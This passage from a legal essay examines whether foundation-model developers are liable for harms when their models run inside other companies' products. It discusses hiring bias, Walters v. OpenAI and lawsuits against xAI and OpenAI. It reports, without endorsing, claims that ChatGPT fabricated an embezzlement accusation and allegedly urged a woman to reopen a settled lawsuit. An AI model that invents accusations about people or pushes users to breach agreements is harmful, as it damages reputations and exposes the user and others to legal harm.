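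Plaintiffs have begun to rely on developers' monitoring of users. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who nearly died of an overdose after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked and stored every word. That case concerns OpenAI's own chatbot, whereas the developer of a model inside someone else's product sees less. In the accountant's case, it would see her CV and score, but perhaps not the hospital's name, her race or the rejection.

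Monitoring is therefore better at catching crude instructions than biased results. A single score of 52 doesn't reveal a disparity, which appears only when someone compares thousands of scores with the applicants' race. The software company and the hospital are better placed than the developer to make that comparison. The developer could run its own check with invented CVs, but it would have no duty to do so under liability tests that depend on knowledge, and a bad result would give plaintiffs the evidence they lack.

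### One flaw shared by many employers

Someone at SafeRent decided that its score should count old debts against tenants, but a foundation model can mark down CVs from certain colleges without its developer having chosen this. The pattern can emerge from training, and small changes in a customer's wording can strengthen or weaken it, as they did with prices in the GPT-4 experiments. A plaintiff will therefore find it harder to prove that the developer should have foreseen the harm, or to name a safer design.

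A flaw in a foundation model can do more damage than a flaw in any one vendor's software. Suppose five employers each wrongly refuse an interview to one qualified applicant in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will reject only about one qualified applicant in 3,000. If they all use products built on one model that wrongly rejects the same people, all five will reject one in five, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

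A shared model could help those applicants bring a class action, because they need a common practice that connects them. The developer would answer, as Workday does, that each customer had its own instructions and settings. The applicants' case would be strongest if they could show the same bias in the model before any customer customised it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025 a Georgia state court decided whether OpenAI was liable for a false statement that ChatGPT had generated. A journalist named Riehl had asked it to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. No such accusation existed. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and found within 90 minutes that the claim was false.

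Walters sued for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no loss, as he conceded under oath.

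Of the court's rulings, the one on fault matters most to other developers. Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Under Walters' theory, she wrote, a developer that operated a language model would be liable for every error, however careful it was. Walters had not tried to rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led its industry in reducing such errors, and Cason relied on that testimony.

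In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the case was too weak to teach much. He adds that OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it, so it will tend to meet that standard while smaller developers may not.

Two of the three grounds would be much weaker if a deployer stood between the model and the reader. Suppose the hospital's screening product falsely states that the accountant lost her last job for theft. The developer's warnings went to the software company, and the recruiter sees only a neat report and has no reason to doubt it. The accountant has also lost a job opportunity, whereas Walters lost nothing. She would still have to prove fault by showing what a careful developer would have done differently. She might have an easier claim against the software company, which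 sent the report to the hospital.

### Suits over what others did with a model

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in federal court in Northern California on March 16, 2026, according to Quartz. Huo (2026), in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reports their allegation that someone made sexual images and videos of them with an app powered by xAI's model, rather than with Grok directly. According to SFist's *Teens sue xAI, allege Grok-powered third-party apps to create sexualized deepfakes* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that xAI licensed its technology to outside developers, some of them overseas, in a way that let it distance itself from liability.

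Lieff Cabraser's *LCHB files class action obo minor victims* (2026), a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, accuses xAI of knowingly designing and profiting from the image generator while refusing to adopt the industry's standard safeguards. On this theory the plaintiffs do not need to show that xAI acted as the app's agent, because the alleged fault is in the model. The app's instructions would matter less than a client's instructions do in the hiring example, where the same CV score may be lawful or unlawful depending on its effects. Making sexual images of real children is illegal whoever the customer is, so xAI could not claim that it needed to know more about the app to recognise the harm. If its own servers produced the images, it also had the means to block them.

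Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a lawsuit against the insurer in breach of a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence. The alleged harm came through someone else's use of the model, but OpenAI supplied the chatbot directly, so it can blame the user but not a deployer.

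### Scholars for and against upstream liability

Commentators disagree about how far up the supply chain liability should go. Chang would hold the supplier liable if the client has handed it the decision. AEI (2025), a free-market think tank, defends the result in *Walters*. It argues that if a newspaper repeats a chatbot's false claim about someone, it is sound policy for the victim to have a better chance of winning against the newspaper than against the chatbot's developer. In its view, the ruling gives developers a reason to warn users and invest in reducing errors.

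The two sides agree about *Walters*. Chang puts the case outside his test because the journalist chose the question and judged the answer. Cason's reasons concerned defamation and did not depend on who held the power to decide, so the case illustrates Chang's test without supporting it. The two sides disagree about clients who do not judge the answer. A newspaper can check a story before printing it, but a hospital that buys a screening product to avoid reading 400 CVs will probably not check the scores, and a rejected applicant never sees them.

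Critics of upstream liability also warn that it would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies, recruiters and similar businesses have survived decades of liability as agents. The comparison works for Workday but less well for a model developer, which is further from the injury and, unlike a recruiter, may not know that its model is helping to fill a job. Chang's reply therefore supports liability for a developer whose engineers built the hospital's product, but offers little support for liability when the developer only sold access.

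Chang expects vendors and clients to divide the cost through indemnities. But if a developer's standard terms require customers to indemnify it, and those customers can pay, the developer would have little reason to change its model.

Henson discusses *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one of the claims over algorithms that have survived early dismissal. The Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. Other appeals courts have read Section 230 more broadly. A developer whose model writes the text itself would find it even harder to argue that the content is somebody else's. Henson argues that such claims will create demand for specialised insurance, since standard policies do not typically cover emotional harm.

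The pricing research complicates both positions. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot audit a pricing agent by examining only its prompts and the underlying model, because the deployer's design also affects prices. This is a reason not to hold the developer solely responsible. Keppo and colleagues suggest that governments restrict data-sharing and encourage companies to use different algorithms, which would reduce the harm without requiring anyone to prove fault.

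The case for holding developers liable is strongest when the flaw is in the unmodified model, because the flaw appears in many products and the developer can fix it once for all of them. Existing legal tests mostly don't cover such flaws. They apply to developers that become closely involved with a particular customer, which gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its engineers away from a hospital's product, including engineers who might have tested it for bias.
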